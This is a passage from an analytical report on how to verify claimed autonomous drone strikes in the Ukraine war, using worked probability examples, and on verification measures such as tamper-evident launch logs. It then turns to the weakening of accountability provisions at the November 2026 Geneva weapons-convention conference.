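Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one still holds given the other findings. Often they do not all hold, because one design decision can explain several findings. For example, an engineer who expects heavy jamming may leave out the antenna, and the drone then needs a capable computer to navigate by camera, whether it chooses its own target or flies to a stored location.

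If every drone without an antenna carries such a computer, finding the computer adds no evidence. The first two findings together then multiply the odds by 10 instead of 40, and the probability after both is 34 percent. Finding the code raises it to 72 percent instead of 91. If the developers also load the same code onto every drone of that model, including those they send to fixed coordinates, finding the code adds no evidence either, and the probability stays at 34 percent.

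A single supplier causes a different problem, because one mistake or one lie can produce all three findings at once. To see how much this matters, the example needs a few more invented numbers:

| Finding | Share of autonomous strikes | Share of other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Capable computer | 80% | 20% |
| Radio silence and no antenna | 80% | 8% |
| Target-selection code | 50% | 10% |
| All three, if independent | 32% | 0.16% |

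Suppose that 500 of 10,000 strikes are autonomous, and that all three findings appear in 160 of those and in about 15 of the other 9,500. The probability that a strike with all three findings was autonomous is then 91 percent again. Now suppose that one agency examines every wreck, and that after 1 strike in 100 it would report all three findings whatever the wreck contained, perhaps because it mixed up parts from two drones or wanted publicity. It would then report all three after about 163 autonomous strikes and 110 others, and the probability would drop to 60 percent. If it did this after 5 strikes in 100, the probability would be 27 percent.

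If three unconnected organisations had each supplied one finding, with the same 1 percent error rate, the probability would still be 89 percent. A single organisation's error would then produce a false case only if the other two findings were true, and few non-autonomous strikes show two of the three findings.

In Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian side supplied the radio monitoring, the wreckage and the analysis of the code, so these three findings should count for less than if they had come from three independent laboratories. Their shared source is no reason to think anyone invented them, and the photographs that Nvidia checked offer some protection against error.

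Staples and Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) both retell the same *New York Times* article, so they add no new findings. Tu.no at least attributes the claim to Ukraine in its headline, where the last two words mean "Ukraine believes".

### Why a lack of evidence proves little

No one has published a flight log showing that software chose a target the drone then hit. That is only weak evidence against autonomous engagements, because they mostly leave no public trace. A weapon with no link to its operator sends no video, so the operator has no recording to leak. If a crew switches off the approval step in a menu, the drone looks the same from the outside, and the impact may destroy the memory that recorded the setting.

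Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of having been autonomous, only 1 in 20 autonomous attacks leaves public evidence, and other attacks never leave false evidence of this kind. Finding no evidence then lowers the probability that the attack was autonomous only to 4.8 percent. If 9 in 10 autonomous attacks left public evidence, finding none would lower it to about 0.5 percent. A government that says it never uses autonomous weapons can therefore make its denial far more convincing by keeping records that would reveal any such use.

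A government can sometimes disprove an accusation directly, because if an operator chose the target, the ground station may have recorded the operator marking it. An army that has such a recording and refuses to show it looks only slightly more suspicious, because it may want to hide how its software works or how far its cameras can see.

### Logs, reviews and access to wreckage

UNIDIR warned in 2021 that any rule relying on a broad definition of autonomy could be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to verify whether a weapon is autonomous. It also complained that verification received little attention in the debate. Several measures would help, though none would settle every case.

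A tamper-evident log is the most direct remedy. Before launch, the ground station would automatically record the software version, the target profile, the engagement area and whether the approval step was on. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing one entry would change every later code. The army would deposit the last code with an outside body that day. The code would not reveal the log's contents. If an investigation followed, the army would hand over the log, and the outside body would check whether it still produced the deposited code.

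A pre-launch log would have shown whether the crew near Chasiv Yar sent out ten drones with permission to attack whatever they found, but not what the drones hit. A drone can also keep a log in flight, but without a link to transmit it, that log is usually lost with the drone. The pre-launch log is therefore more likely to survive, and for a weapon that nobody supervises, it contains most of what people decided.

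Armies would object that an opened log reveals launch sites, tactics and the objects their software can recognise. Inspectors could read it in confidence or after the war, since the deposited code would still expose any change. Forgery is a harder problem, because the code proves that nobody altered the log after it was deposited, not that the log was accurate when the ground station wrote it. An army could feed the recorder false settings, or deposit no log for an attack it wanted to hide. Investigators could catch some of this by numbering every drone's log and checking the numbers against wreckage, but an army determined to cheat would have a good chance of success.

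Disclosing weapon reviews would show what governments permit their weapons to do. A government could publish how many weapons it had reviewed, how many it had approved for autonomous engagement, and what limits it had set on targets and places. With this information, outsiders would have had to do much less guessing about what the Pentagon had approved. However, disclosure could help an enemy learn which drones keep attacking after they lose their link. Publishing totals without naming weapons would reduce that risk, but the status of any particular weapon would remain unknown.

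Companies and exporting states also want to protect their software. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, was protecting an export, although it also had the most to gain from an independent check of that drone's software. Reviewers do not necessarily need the source code, because they could test the finished weapon on objects its software was not trained on and publish its error rates.

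If outside experts had independent access to wreckage, the evidence would not depend on a single supplier. They could photograph a wreck before anyone moved it, copy its memory, and deposit a hash of the copy so that nobody could add files later without being detected. Two laboratories could then read the same data separately. In Zaporizhzhia, this might have settled whether the target-selection code came from the drone that killed three people or from another Molniya.

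The country holding the wreck may refuse outside experts access because they could leak what it has learned about defeating the drone. The country that launched the drone can claim that somebody planted the parts before the experts arrived, and careful records can answer that claim only for the period after the experts take over. Access would also be unrealistic on much of the front line, where retrieving a wreck can get people killed.

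### What the November 2026 conference decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Jurist, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only at the end of that period whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

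The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, a clear majority, that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons.

Løvold describes how the text shrank during the final night. At about two in the morning, under the draft, states were still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

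*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports two assessments of the outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, while the broadcaster Swissinfo called it a minimal consensus. The ministry has a point, because states had never before agreed to draft an instrument, but any of them can veto the draft, so it may not get far.

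The draft texts contain no clear duty to record the use of autonomous weapons, and none to disclose it. The GGE on LAWS came closest in its December 2025 draft, which would have required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war. Because these mechanisms are internal, the reports could stay inside the army, and they would not have to cover lawful autonomous engagements. The draft only encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

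A later draft, from July 2026, went somewhat further. The ICRC noted that one paragraph required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability could have become a duty to keep logs, since nobody can trace a decision that left no record. Even then, the army would not have had to share the logs.

The text then got weaker. On 3 September, the expert group's chair said that one late paragraph now contained only the essentials "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This was probably the paragraph on internal investigations. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15 hours of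 the talks. According to 谭, they also had the group drop a reference to ethical considerations and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so the United States may have objected more to accepting them internationally than to their content.

These reports all go back to one *Washington Post* article, which used documents and three unnamed people to describe a meeting held with the cameras off. Austria's public statement a week later supports part of the story. Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which the delegate did not name, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

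It is unclear whether traceability remained in the adopted report. The summaries of the *Post* article do not list it among the deletions, but in July it was in the same paragraph as the words that were deleted. When the chair presented the adopted report, he mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that people can understand how such weapons are used and what effects to expect. He did not mention recording or disclosing attacks, but his short summary could have left out a minor provision.

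Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report did not fully reflect the expert group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In 2027 or 2028, the group could add a duty to keep logs. Russia has said that each state should decide the forms and methods of human control, and it would probably take the same view of records that let outsiders check that control.
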